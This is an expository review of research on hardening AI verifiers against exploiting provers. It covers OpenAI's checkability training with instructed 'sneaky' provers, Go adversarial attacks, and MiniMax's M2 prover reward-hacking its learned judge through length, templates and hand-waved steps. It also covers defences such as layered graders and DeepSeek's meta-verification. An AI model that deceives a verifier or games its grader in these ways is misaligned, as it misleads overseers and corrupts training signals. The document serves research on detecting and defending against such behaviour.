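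Go programs therefore became robust to the attacks they had seen, but only partly robust to new attacks of the same kind. Image classifiers resist such new attacks better, probably in part because attacking them takes little compute. A PGD attack takes a few dozen steps, so a classifier can train on a new attack for every image. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Hardening a verifier is more like the Go case, because finding exploits with a prover also requires a training run.

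### What developers have tried since

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games that Wang's team supplied, the probability of a successful cyclic attack fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with the mixed one. Those games come from an old attacker, so the result doesn't show how the mixed network would fare against an attacker trained against it.

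KataGo's developers released its first official version with transformer networks in July 2026. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and plan to use them for self-play too. Tseng's transformer lost to a cyclic attacker, so greater strength and a new design do not show that the weakness is gone.

Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to find attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose a program to rings before an attacker does, and using defences that keep learning while an attacker probes them. They are hopeful because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation.

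### How far this carries over to verifiers

The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so when an attacker beats KataGo, the game shows that KataGo misjudged the position and becomes a correctly labelled training example. Attacked images keep their original labels, because changing each colour value by 8 steps does not change what the image shows. But changing a single sign can make a correct written proof wrong, so somebody has to establish that an accepted proof is wrong before a developer can use it to harden the verifier.

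Wang's and Tseng's attackers could also play against a frozen program until their compute ran out. This is closer to reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier, where the prover gets thousands of updates, than to an outsider submitting a few solutions. But a Go attacker has to keep KataGo misjudging the board for much of a game while KataGo searches ahead, whereas a prover needs to get only one wrong solution accepted.

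Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to favour the defender. KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker has few legal moves at each turn, and self-play already trains the program against an opponent. Language models that serve as verifiers have none of these advantages, but they learn from a much wider range of material than one program's games against itself, which might expose them to some of the errors that a prover would find.

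## Sneaky provers in OpenAI's checkability training

Hardening a verifier requires exploits with reliable labels, which are easy to get when every problem has a known answer. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used such problems to repeatedly retrain a verifier on wrong solutions from a prover they had instructed to cheat. They call the procedure checkability training. Its design comes from a smaller experiment at the University of Toronto.

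### The verifier has to commit first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, on yes-or-no questions. They rewarded the verifier for correct answers, and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the correct answer was no. The two networks' rewards therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

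Whether this game produces a sound verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, half of the true answers are yes, and the prover's loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, p is zero on half the questions, and the loss there is infinite. If the messages carry no information, the verifier can only set p to 0.5 every time, for a loss of 0.69. The prover therefore does better by telling the verifier nothing, which Anil and colleagues call the "flood-the-zone" failure.

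If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it needs a rule that works against whatever the prover does next. The team proved that, with this order of play, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound, provided that the verifier can choose such a rule. If both players commit at the same time, there is still an equilibrium with a complete and sound verifier, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

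Finding a verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so the team alternated updates to the two networks and checked afterwards whether the verifier was robust. In the harder of two tasks, each image was a grid of 10 × 10 pixels containing one red or blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover saw all of it and sent a message of 32 numbers, and it was trained to convince the verifier that the plus was blue, whatever its true colour. It learned to send the position of the plus when the plus was blue, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find.

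Accuracy during training could not show that the verifier was sound, because the verifier might have been relying on a "tell", a feature of the messages that happened to correlate with the right answer. The team therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by using the verifier's gradients to adjust the 32 numbers of each message directly to find the most convincing message.

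The frozen verifier accepted every true claim. It rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims. (The paper's results tables head these figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts true claims cannot have a precision of zero. The figures make sense as specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is the word in the caption.)

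The 99% is a best case. The verifier's performance on this task fluctuated during training, and the team reported the best of four runs at the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages. They therefore used the same attack to select the verifier and to measure it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) criticises the protocol, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier cannot ask questions, for its limited formal strength. Kirchner's team kept that protocol and scaled it up to language models.

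### One round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for both the prover and the verifier. They measured the verifier's size as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the prover, so a verifier of size 10⁻³ was pretrained with a thousandth as much. The problems came from GSM8K, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT wrote. Half went to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. As in the work by Cobbe's team, only the final answer determined whether a solution counted as correct.

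Each round starts with the verifier. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and gives each a score V, which can be any number. Its loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)) + λV², where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the first term is 0.13. It is 0.69 if they tie and 2.13 if the wrong one scores 2 points higher. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, adding a constant to every score for a problem would not change the loss. Because the loss compares solutions to the same problem, learning which problems are easy does not help the verifier. But the scores also have no natural cut-off for acceptance, so the team's robustness tests use rankings and average scores instead of a false-positive rate.

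The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. It is a single model, randomly instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to make the flaw too obvious.

At the end of the round, the prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models return to their original parameters, so only the data carries over. It contains solutions from the base prover and the prover of each earlier round, half correct and half wrong. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so each round's exploits make up a smaller share as rounds accumulate.

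This design avoids at least the simplest form of the circling that makes GANs unstable, because every new verifier is trained on the old exploits again. It also makes the rounds comparable, because the prover always starts from the same place. If the prover needs more steps to fool a later verifier, the reason must be the verifier's data or chance.

The team proved a theorem like Anil's for this game, but the theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. A language model is much more limited, and the researchers had no guarantee that training would find the equilibrium.

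### Three rewards for the prover

The team tried three rewards:

- Signed relative convincingness subtracts the average score of the group (solutions to the same problem in the same role) from each solution's score. A solution that does not beat the average earns −1. One that does earns its centred score if it fits the role, and minus that score if it does not.
- Correctness-gated convincingness gives a solution the verifier's score if it fits the role, and a fixed −2 if it does not.
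- Convincingness alone gives every solution the verifier's score and has no roles.

Here is what each reward would give four invented solutions written in the sneaky role, where a wrong answer fits the role:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
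| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The theorem requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any solution that does not. Correctness gating satisfies this requirement as long as no score falls below −2. The signed relative reward was designed to violate it. For example, a correct solution that scored 0.2 above the group's average would earn the sneaky prover −0.2, which is better than the −1 for an unconvincing wrong solution. Even so, the signed relative reward worked better in practice.

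The last row of the table suggests why. With correctness gating, even a completely unconvincing wrong solution earns more than a convincing correct one, so the sneaky prover can immediately raise its reward by writing any wrong answer. With the signed relative reward, a wrong answer earns a positive reward only if it is more convincing than average. In the gated runs, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

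Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward pushed the two roles into different styles early on. If 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong, a verifier could be 95% accurate without checking any arithmetic, by recognising the style as a "tell" like the one Anil described.

To test the idea, the team trained a very small classifier to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 0.5 means guessing. With the signed relative reward, the score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With correctness gating, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. This fits the explanation, though the team says it may not have found the best settings for the gated reward, or the verifier may have needed more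 rounds.

Rewarding the prover only for convincingness is the closest of the three schemes to ordinary training against a reward model, since it does not explicitly reward deception. The team trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, added correct and wrong solutions from the whole run to the verifier's training data, and repeated the process. Overoptimisation generally set in later with each round. However, training on these accidental exploits made the verifiers more robust to sneaky provers trained with the other two rewards in only some cases.

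### Wrong solutions that improve with practice

The main experiment used the signed relative reward and a verifier of size 10⁻³. Within each round, both provers' solutions became steadily more convincing. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but dipped towards the end of the round, possibly because it shared its parameters with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the team stopped the round at that point. Later rounds took longer to reach that point.

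OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, explains this by saying that an exploit stops working once the verifier has trained on it, so the prover has to find a different one.

The wrong solutions did change during training. An early one answered a question about unsold lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one answered a question about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. Its only error was claiming that 1,150 / 400 = 3.25, which led it to charge each flatmate $100 for half of four gallons. The true quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75.

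To measure the change, the team had GPT-4 grade small parts of the sneaky solutions. The average grade rose over the rounds, while the lowest grade in each solution stayed very low, so the solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could spot, but more of the surrounding text was correct.

As late as round 3, obvious errors could still fool the verifier. One high-scoring solution treated November as having 11 days, counted 14 days from the start of November to the end of February, and computed 70 / 75 as 16.67.

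In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, human checkers also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions from later rounds. Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions limited its accuracy gain to about half of what OpenAI reports for training on correct answers alone.

### Attacks by separate sneaky provers

A sneaky prover that shares parameters with a helpful one may struggle for reasons unrelated to the verifier. The team therefore trained new, purely sneaky provers against the verifiers from rounds 0 to 4. One attacker was trained with the signed relative reward, one with the correctness-gated reward, and one with convincingness alone. The convincingness-only attacker is sneaky only in effect, since its reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is wrong.

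The first two attackers succeeded if 95% of their solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The attacker trained only to be convincing succeeded if its accuracy dropped below 20%.

Attackers needed more training steps to exploit verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. No attacker exploited a verifier of size 10⁻² from any round after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. At size 10⁻³, attackers trained on either the signed relative reward or convincingness alone kept succeeding until round 4.

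This was a proper test with fresh attackers, and the verifier did better than the Go programs. Two of the three rewards also differed from the one used in training, so the verifier had not merely memorised its old opponents. But the test measures how much effort an attacker needs, and with a limit of 8,000 steps it could have missed many attacks that take longer to find.

Suppose a prover writes an exploit once in 10 million solutions and produces 1,000 solutions per training step. The exploit would then appear once every 10,000 steps on average, and the chance of it never appearing in 8,000 steps is e^(−0.8), or 45%. In almost half of such runs, the verifier would seem robust even though the exploit existed. An attacker that had already found the exploit, or that started from a model more likely to write it, could succeed far sooner. Egashira's instruction-trained Qwen missed the "python"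 exploit in the same way.

All of Kirchner and colleagues' methods also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. This somewhat constrained the attackers' training, but an outside attacker could train without the penalty.

The definition of a successful attack is also strict. An attacker could fool the verifier completely on one problem in ten and still fail the test, because its average score would be too low. An attacker trained only on convincingness could reduce accuracy from 60% to 30% and still count as unsuccessful. Either outcome would be a serious problem for a developer who plans to use the verifier for reinforcement learning.

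### Picking the best of many solutions

The team's other robustness test was a version of best-of-n selection. For each problem, it took n/2 correct and n/2 wrong solutions from the current helpful prover and checked whether the verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. A random choice would be right half the time. Fixing the proportions keeps the verifier from looking better in later rounds just because the prover has become more accurate.

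At n = 2, the result is one minus the selection error that Arunkumar's team measured. At larger n, the result depends more on the verifier's worst mistakes. If 1% of wrong solutions score above every correct one, the verifier picks a correct solution about 99% of the time at n = 2, 73% at n = 64, and 28% at n = 256.

Accuracy on this test improved over the rounds, but each round's verifier judged solutions from the same round's helpful prover. The verifier might have become better at judging, or the prover might have started writing solutions that are easier to judge. Either change would help a developer who deploys the pair together, but only the first improves the verifier. The wrong solutions in this test also came from the helpful prover, which wasn't rewarded for being wrong.

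### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Checkability training worked only for some sizes of verifier. These were the results at four sizes:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Unstable training, weak provers and garbled solutions |
| 10⁻³ | More robust over the rounds, but two of three attackers succeeded until round 4 |
| 10⁻² | No successful attack after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
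| 1 | No gain in robustness over the rounds |

Training dynamics were similar for verifiers between 1/1000 and about 1/60 of the prover's size. With the smallest verifier, one prover answered a question about a father's age with a long string of phrases about defining useful concepts, then gave a total of 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read.

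Kirchner and colleagues offer a possible reason for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work. A verifier as capable as the prover may make mistakes that the prover can easily imitate, because the two models are so alike. The second suggestion is somewhat surprising, since larger verifiers were harder to exploit up to 10⁻². If it is right, developers cannot make a verifier more robust just by making it bigger, and would want one that makes different mistakes from the prover.

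The settings may also have caused the failures at 10⁻⁴ and at equal size, so those failures are weak evidence that these sizes cannot work. The team mainly tuned the proportions of old and new solutions in the verifier's data. It did this only for the signed relative reward at size 10⁻³, choosing the proportions according to whether robustness increased over the rounds, and then reused them at the other sizes. The increase at 10⁻³ is therefore partly a result of selection. The result at 10⁻² is more convincing because that verifier did better with settings that had not been chosen for it.

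### How far the claim of robustness goes

In its general summary, OpenAI describes the result as a "robust verifier" that can distinguish correct solutions even from misleading ones. Kirchner and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call their attacks far from complete and write that they know of no simple way to test robustness against every sneaky prover in the model family. Their attackers had access only to the verifier's scores, not to its gradients. The team says a fuller test would include a variety of common attacks, both ones that use the gradients and ones that only query the verifier.

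All of OpenAI's sneaky provers came from the GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school math problems, which are fairly easy and have solutions that follow a standard pattern. There are far fewer ways to get such a problem wrong than a long proof, and a different model might make errors that the GPT-4 provers rarely tried. The verifier's training also depended on an answer key throughout. The team hopes that a verifier trained on problems with known answers will also work on problems without them, but it could not test this with a single dataset.

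The evidence only shows that, within one family of models and one kind of problem, training on sneaky solutions made it harder for a new sneaky prover to fool the verifier. At one model size, the attacks failed for as long as the team ran them. The training worked better than the nine rounds in Go, perhaps because a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem is easier to recognise than a ring of stones that will be captured.

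### A sneaky translator that knows the answer

In Kirchner's method, the same prover has to find the answer and explain it in a checkable way, which may be why it loses accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split these tasks between two models. They trained the solver only to get answers right, then froze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. It must keep the solver's answer when playing the faithful role and argue for a wrong one when playing the sneaky role.

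The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer. Without it, the translator would have to solve the problem to be sure of avoiding the right answer, and a weak model might write a correct solution by accident. With the answer, it can focus on being convincing, which makes it a stronger attacker, at least for problems near the limit of the prover's ability.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2-1.5B. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translator's solutions were right for 56.9%. The translator changed the solver's answer in only 0.2% of cases. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game reached 22.3% accuracy.

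That reproduction differed from the original in several ways, including its models, training algorithm and verifier loss, and it also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Kim and Lee report that the original game lost about 20 points on its own benchmark and their version lost 35, so part of the gap may come from the reproduction. They also suggest that the prover in the original game performs worse because it cannot reason privately before writing its explanation.

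There is little evidence on soundness. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1, which Kim and Lee take as a sign of a more robust verifier, but they did not run separate attacks. Unlike Kirchner's, their mixture of past solutions gives round i a weight proportional to 2^i, so by round 8 the newest solutions make up about half of the mixture and those from round 0 about 0.2%. A verifier that starts from scratch each round could easily miss an old exploit that appears so rarely, but nobody has tested whether it does.

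Faithfulness creates a further difficulty because the solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on these a faithful translator defends a wrong answer. To discourage convincing defenses, the translator's reward is minus the solution's relative score when that solution beats the group's average. But a solution at or below the average gets −2, and with four solutions in a group the relative score cannot exceed about 1.7, so a wrong answer that scores above average always earns more than one that scores below. The translator still has an incentive to make the solver's mistakes look somewhat better than average, and the system depends on the verifier to reject them. Kim and Lee do not report how often it does.

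One of their examples also raises doubts about what "checkable" came to mean. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. By round 8, the faithful translator listed 42 and 126 and answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator listed the same numbers but answered 126. The two solutions differ only in the final number, so a verifier could tell them apart only by doing the addition itself. Kim and Lee regard the faithful version as more concise and did not test either version on people.

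### Sneaky errors for training a diagnostician

*Hide and Seek with LLMs*, which Zou, Wei and colleagues presented at the AAAI-26 conference, instead uses sneaky errors to train a model to explain what is wrong with a solution. One model, Qwen3-4B, plays two roles under different instructions. In the first, it writes a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. In the second, it compares that solution with the correct answer and reports the error. A separate, fixed model then tries to correct the solution using only the solution and the report.

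The sneaky role earns most of its reward simply for being wrong. Under the paper's formulas, a well-formatted solution earns at most 0.05 if it is correct, about 0.61 if it is wrong but the other two models diagnose and correct it, and about 0.99 if it is wrong and they do neither. The diagnosing role is rewarded for noticing the error and helping the third model fix it.

The team compared how hard the errors were to correct by having five language models diagnose and correct them. The models failed on 56% of the errors from the full game, 39% of those from a prover trained to fool a scoring model (which the team presents as Kirchner's approach), and 27% of those from a prover rewarded only for being wrong.

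The difference comes from the tricks that provers used when trained without the full game. The prover rewarded only for being wrong wrote a correct solution and then changed the final answer in 32% of its solutions. The prover trained against the scoring model included an obvious error, or even an admission of one, in 95% of its solutions, apparently because the scoring model gave higher scores to solutions that acknowledged mistakes. With the full game, 93% of the solutions had neither defect. A sneaky prover gives the verifier little to learn from if it can earn its reward with tricks like these.

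This is not a fair test of checkability training, though, because it used an existing reward model for scoring, and the paper does not describe retraining that model. Kirchner's verifier would have trained on the self-incriminating solutions in the next round and probably learned to reject them. The team also selected its final checkpoint for the lowest correction rate, and the test set had only 94 problems.

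Zou and colleagues also report that their trained diagnoses raised the five models' average correction rates by 17 to 31 points over the models' own diagnoses. They measured this on errors from the sneaky role that the diagnosing role had trained against, so the result does not show how well the diagnoses would work against a new attacker. The diagnosing role also had the correct answer, and the third model did not see the original problem, so a diagnosis that simply gave the answer would have helped the third model as much as one that located the mistake.

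## Proof-writing models trained against learned graders at MiniMax and DeepSeek

The sneaky provers in the last three experiments worked on problems with known answers, so a program could identify their wrong solutions. Written proofs have no such answer key, so the grader has to be a model that reads the argument.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have both trained provers against learned graders. Neither company told its prover to deceive, but MiniMax's prover learned to exploit its grader.

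### A run that looked healthy

MiniMax first trained a prover against a learned grader while developing its M2 series. A single judge model scored each proof against a rubric, a list of what a good proof of that problem should contain, and the prover received that score as its reward. The scores looked good for the first several hundred training steps.

MiniMax later compared the judge's marks with an independent scorer's. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer grew from about 2.9% to 8.0%, according to *MaxProof*, a 2026 post on the company's website.

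MiniMax's false-positive rate is a share of all proofs, while the rate f used earlier is a share of the wrong ones. If the prover was right 60% of the time throughout, a rise from 2.9% to 8.0% of all proofs means f rose from about 7% to 20%. If the prover also became less accurate, f rose by less.

The measure also leaves out proofs that are only partly right. For *MaxProof*, the longer paper on the same project, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a second judge mark 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 that had perfect training scores. It judged 5 correct, 15 partially correct and 10 incorrect. The average mark was 0.99 in training and 0.55 from the second judge.

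The second judge could be too harsh, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant and cannot make two curves diverge. The bias may not have been fixed, though. The prover's style changed a great deal during the run, and a judge biased against the new style would give later proofs lower scores even if the mathematics stayed the same.

The same pattern appears in other subjects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions and compared their training reward with scores from a panel of reference judges. Training against GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, raised the reward sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Training against a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time reduced this gap but did not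 eliminate it.

### Four exploits and the proofs that used them

Chen and colleagues group what the M2 prover learned into four exploits:

- Length. Visible proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the hidden reasoning before them grew even faster. A long proof is more likely to contain what the rubric asks for, and gaps are harder to spot in it.
- Format. Numbered step headings, "Verification" sections and similar templates spread to 70–80% of proofs. Openings such as "To prove" fell from about 80% to 10%, while "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.
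- Shortcuts. The prover wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" where the hard part of the argument belonged.
- The judge's particular tastes. The prover picked up the phrasings that this judge rewarded and the kinds of error that it tended to forgive.

The paper illustrates each exploit with one proof that earned a perfect training score and at most 0.1 from the second judge. The format example concerns tiles with a shape shown in a figure, but the figure was missing from the problem text, so no prover could have proved the right result. The prover tried several shapes, assumed a 2 × 2 square because that gave the neatest answer, and presented the result in tidy numbered steps. As with the shortened stories in Wen's experiment, the prover could gain little from this problem except the grader's approval.

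The shortcut example concerns "unlucky" numbers, which cannot be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with whole numbers x and y above 1. The prover claimed that the square of every odd number from 3 up is unlucky, and wrote only that "plugging in" leads to a contradiction. The second judge rejected this with a counterexample, 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1). But that fraction equals 8, and 9 is unlucky because it would require (3y − x)(3y + x) = 8, whose only solution in positive whole numbers is x = y = 1. The prover's claim is still false, because 225, the square of 15, equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1). The prover's final answer, that there are infinitely many unlucky numbers, is correct, because the square of every odd prime is unlucky.

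The judge also made a mistake in the length example, a 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem about moving coins between six boxes. The prover answered that a certain enormous number of coins can end up in the last box, but it didn't prove this and relied mainly on having found nothing to rule it out. The judge declared the answer itself wrong, claiming that 2⁵ leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by 2011. That claim is false because 2⁵ is 32, and *IMO 2010 #5* (Wolstenholme, 2014) gives a solution in which the coins do reach the target.

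In both cases, the training judge gave full marks to a correct answer with an unsound argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) found that such answers are common in models' mathematical work. A strict examiner would probably also have marked both proofs close to zero. But the second judge is clearly not a reliable measure of correctness, so the 8.0% and the 10 incorrect proofs out of 30 are estimates with an unknown error.

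The remaining example, a proof about a two-player game from the 2019 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, illustrates the judge's preferences. The proof counted how many boundary points one player could block but did not cover every route open to the other. Chen and colleagues concede that a single proof cannot easily demonstrate this exploit, because the exploit depends on what the judge rewards.

All four examples are better evidence that the judge accepted unproved claims than that a particular feature of the text caused this. The visible proofs are 4,700 to 6,900 characters long, well short of the 10,000 reached in the run, and most use the same template. A cleaner test would vary only the length or format of an argument and compare the marks.

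### Nine warning signals

MiniMax afterwards built a dashboard of nine signals to catch such a run earlier. Three come from the scores:

- a gap between training and evaluation scores
- an abnormal split of the scores into two clusters
- a difference between scores on proof problems and on other problems

Five come from the text:

- the length of the proofs and of the hidden reasoning
- convergence on one template
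- convergence on one opening
- how often the hidden reasoning contains self-corrections of the "Wait" kind
- how often the proof waves its hands at a difficult step

The ninth is a combined hacking score.

A developer can track most of the text signals at every step because they take little more than a word count or a search, whereas independently marking every proof would take much more work. But the signals measure changes in style, which can be harmless. Longer proofs may be more complete, and nothing is wrong with opening a proof with "We are given". MiniMax also chose the signals after seeing how this run failed, so the next exploit may not show up in any of them.

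### The M3 grader, layer by layer

For its next series, M3, MiniMax replaced the single judge with four layers:

1. Rules written in code give zero to empty proofs, unfinished reasoning, repetitive boilerplate and proofs over a length limit, before any judge sees them. This also blocks some of the near-empty answers that can fool judge models.
2. A separate model rewrites the proof in a common format, stripping out the fixed openings, step headings and verification sections.
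3. Three judges, built from two different models, score the rewritten proof. Two of them use a rubric, and the third has none and looks for errors itself.
4. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

The judges were leading models from outside MiniMax. DeepSeek used its own model as the verifier, but MiniMax considered its M series too weak at checking proofs to do the same.

This invented example shows what the minimum does to the reward, with scores out of 7:

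| Proof | Rubric judge 1 | Rubric judge 2 | Judge without rubric | Lowest score | Advantage with judge 1 alone | Advantage with lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | +0.65 | +1.53 |
| Polished but unsound | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | +1.09 | −0.65 |
| Incomplete | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| No real progress | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.53 | −1.09 |

If the first judge's score were the only reward, training would reinforce the unsound proof more than any other. Rewarding the lowest of the three judges' scores instead makes that proof less likely, because one judge found the flaw. Taking the minimum doesn't protect against a flaw that all three judges miss.

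MiniMax prioritized avoiding false positives, accepting more false negatives as a result, because the two errors have different consequences in reinforcement learning. The prover learns to reproduce a wrongly accepted proof, while a wrongly rejected one usually wastes only one attempt among many. Outside evidence partly supports this choice. Arunkumar and colleagues found that overly generous verifiers did more damage per unit of corruption than overly harsh ones, but harsh errors also did damage.

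Another rule discards a whole group of proofs when their scores are nearly equal. The advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so it magnifies small differences. If three proofs score 5.0 and a fourth scores 5.1, the fourth gets an advantage of about +1.7, the same as if it had scored 7 and the others 0, even though a difference of 0.1 between two model judgements is probably noise. The rule could also limit the damage when every proof in a group uses the same exploit and earns the same score, although the prover would then stop learning from that problem.

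MiniMax aims the first two layers mainly at the format and taste exploits, the several judges at the shortcuts, and the minimum score at false positives in general. In the four published M2 examples, catching the flawed proofs would probably have depended mostly on the judges, because the proofs were not extremely long and rewriting "it can be shown" in a neutral format does not supply the missing step.

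Rewriting also carries a risk, because a capable model might quietly complete an unfinished argument. MiniMax met a similar problem in its later search system, where the verifier could fill gaps in a proof and then approve the result. MiniMax instructed the verifier to separate what the proof contains from what the verifier inferred, and reports that this brought some of the largest gains. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), changing only the prompt raised one model's precision, the share of accepted proofs that were correct, from 33% to 77%.

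### What the M3 results can tell

MiniMax reports no figures from M3's training for the measure that rose from 2.9% to 8.0% in M2, so the two graders cannot be compared directly. MiniMax's main evidence comes from the finished system.

That system's proof search is similar to DeepSeek's. It drafts 32 proofs, scores each four times and keeps the lowest score, then repairs or rewrites the best ones for up to ten rounds. Pairs of proofs then compete, and a model votes for the better one. In two contests with six problems each, nine of the final proofs received full marks, and Chen and colleagues report that an expert review found all nine complete and correct. This is encouraging, but with only nine proofs, the true error rate could be as high as about 28% at 95% confidence.

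The grader may also have shaped how M3 writes. On three fairly routine problems, its proofs were correct but worked through every case instead of finding the main idea. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the minimum score, which rewards the argument that is hardest to fault. On one problem, the search found a proof worth 6 out of 7, but the final vote selected one worth 2 because the voting model preferred how it was written.

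MiniMax also trained M3 to grade proofs, since calling several outside models for every proof is slow. For each proof, the reference was the criticism from the judge that scored it lowest. M3 had to list the errors and choose one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong", with 70% of the reward for matching the reference's errors and 30% for the verdict. A model that always gave the same mild verdict would therefore earn little.

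As a result, the model that writes the proofs and the one that selects them learned the same standard of correctness. MiniMax counts this as an advantage because the parts of the system agree. But an exploit that survived training also has a good chance of surviving selection. The search stops early only when two proofs have perfect scores, because two false positives are less likely than one. That helps much less if both proofs contain the same mistake, as can happen when one began as a repair of the other.

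### DeepSeek's check on the verifier's criticisms

DeepSeek did not freeze its grader. Shao and colleagues trained the verifier and the prover in turn, starting with 17,503 contest problems. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians marked a random sample of the proofs with 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier had to write an analysis of a proof and then a score s′, and earned

1 − |s′ − s|,

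where s is the mathematicians' score. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 earns 0.5, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier could give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. It would look accurate on the marked proofs, but its criticisms would be useless for fixing them, and its verdicts on new proofs would be unreliable.

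Shao's team therefore added a check on the verifier's criticisms, called meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model learned from those grades to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward for an accurate score by the second model's grade, so a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 but invents the flaw earns nothing.

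The average mark for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so the gain was in the verifier's reasons. However, the second model gave these marks, so they measure progress on the quantity used in training.

The check prevents false accusations but not missed errors, which are the mistakes a prover can exploit. Its instructions tell the model to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. During the verifier's training, the mathematicians' scores penalise missed errors. Once the prover writes new proofs that no mathematician has marked, something else must penalise them.

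### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

A prover can also look for faults in its own work. Shao and colleagues first found that a prover asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They changed the reward so that the prover wrote a proof followed by its own analysis and score s′, and earned

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

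where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and m is the mark that the check gives to the prover's analysis. (A response in the wrong format earns zero.) If m = 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The prover earns most by repairing a flaw before it finishes. If it cannot and the verifier notices the flaw, admitting that the flaw is fatal earns 0.24 and claiming success earns nothing. In the last row, where the verifier misses the flaw, a prover that honestly gives its wrong proof a 0 earns 0.76, and one that claims success earns 1.00, because the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong.

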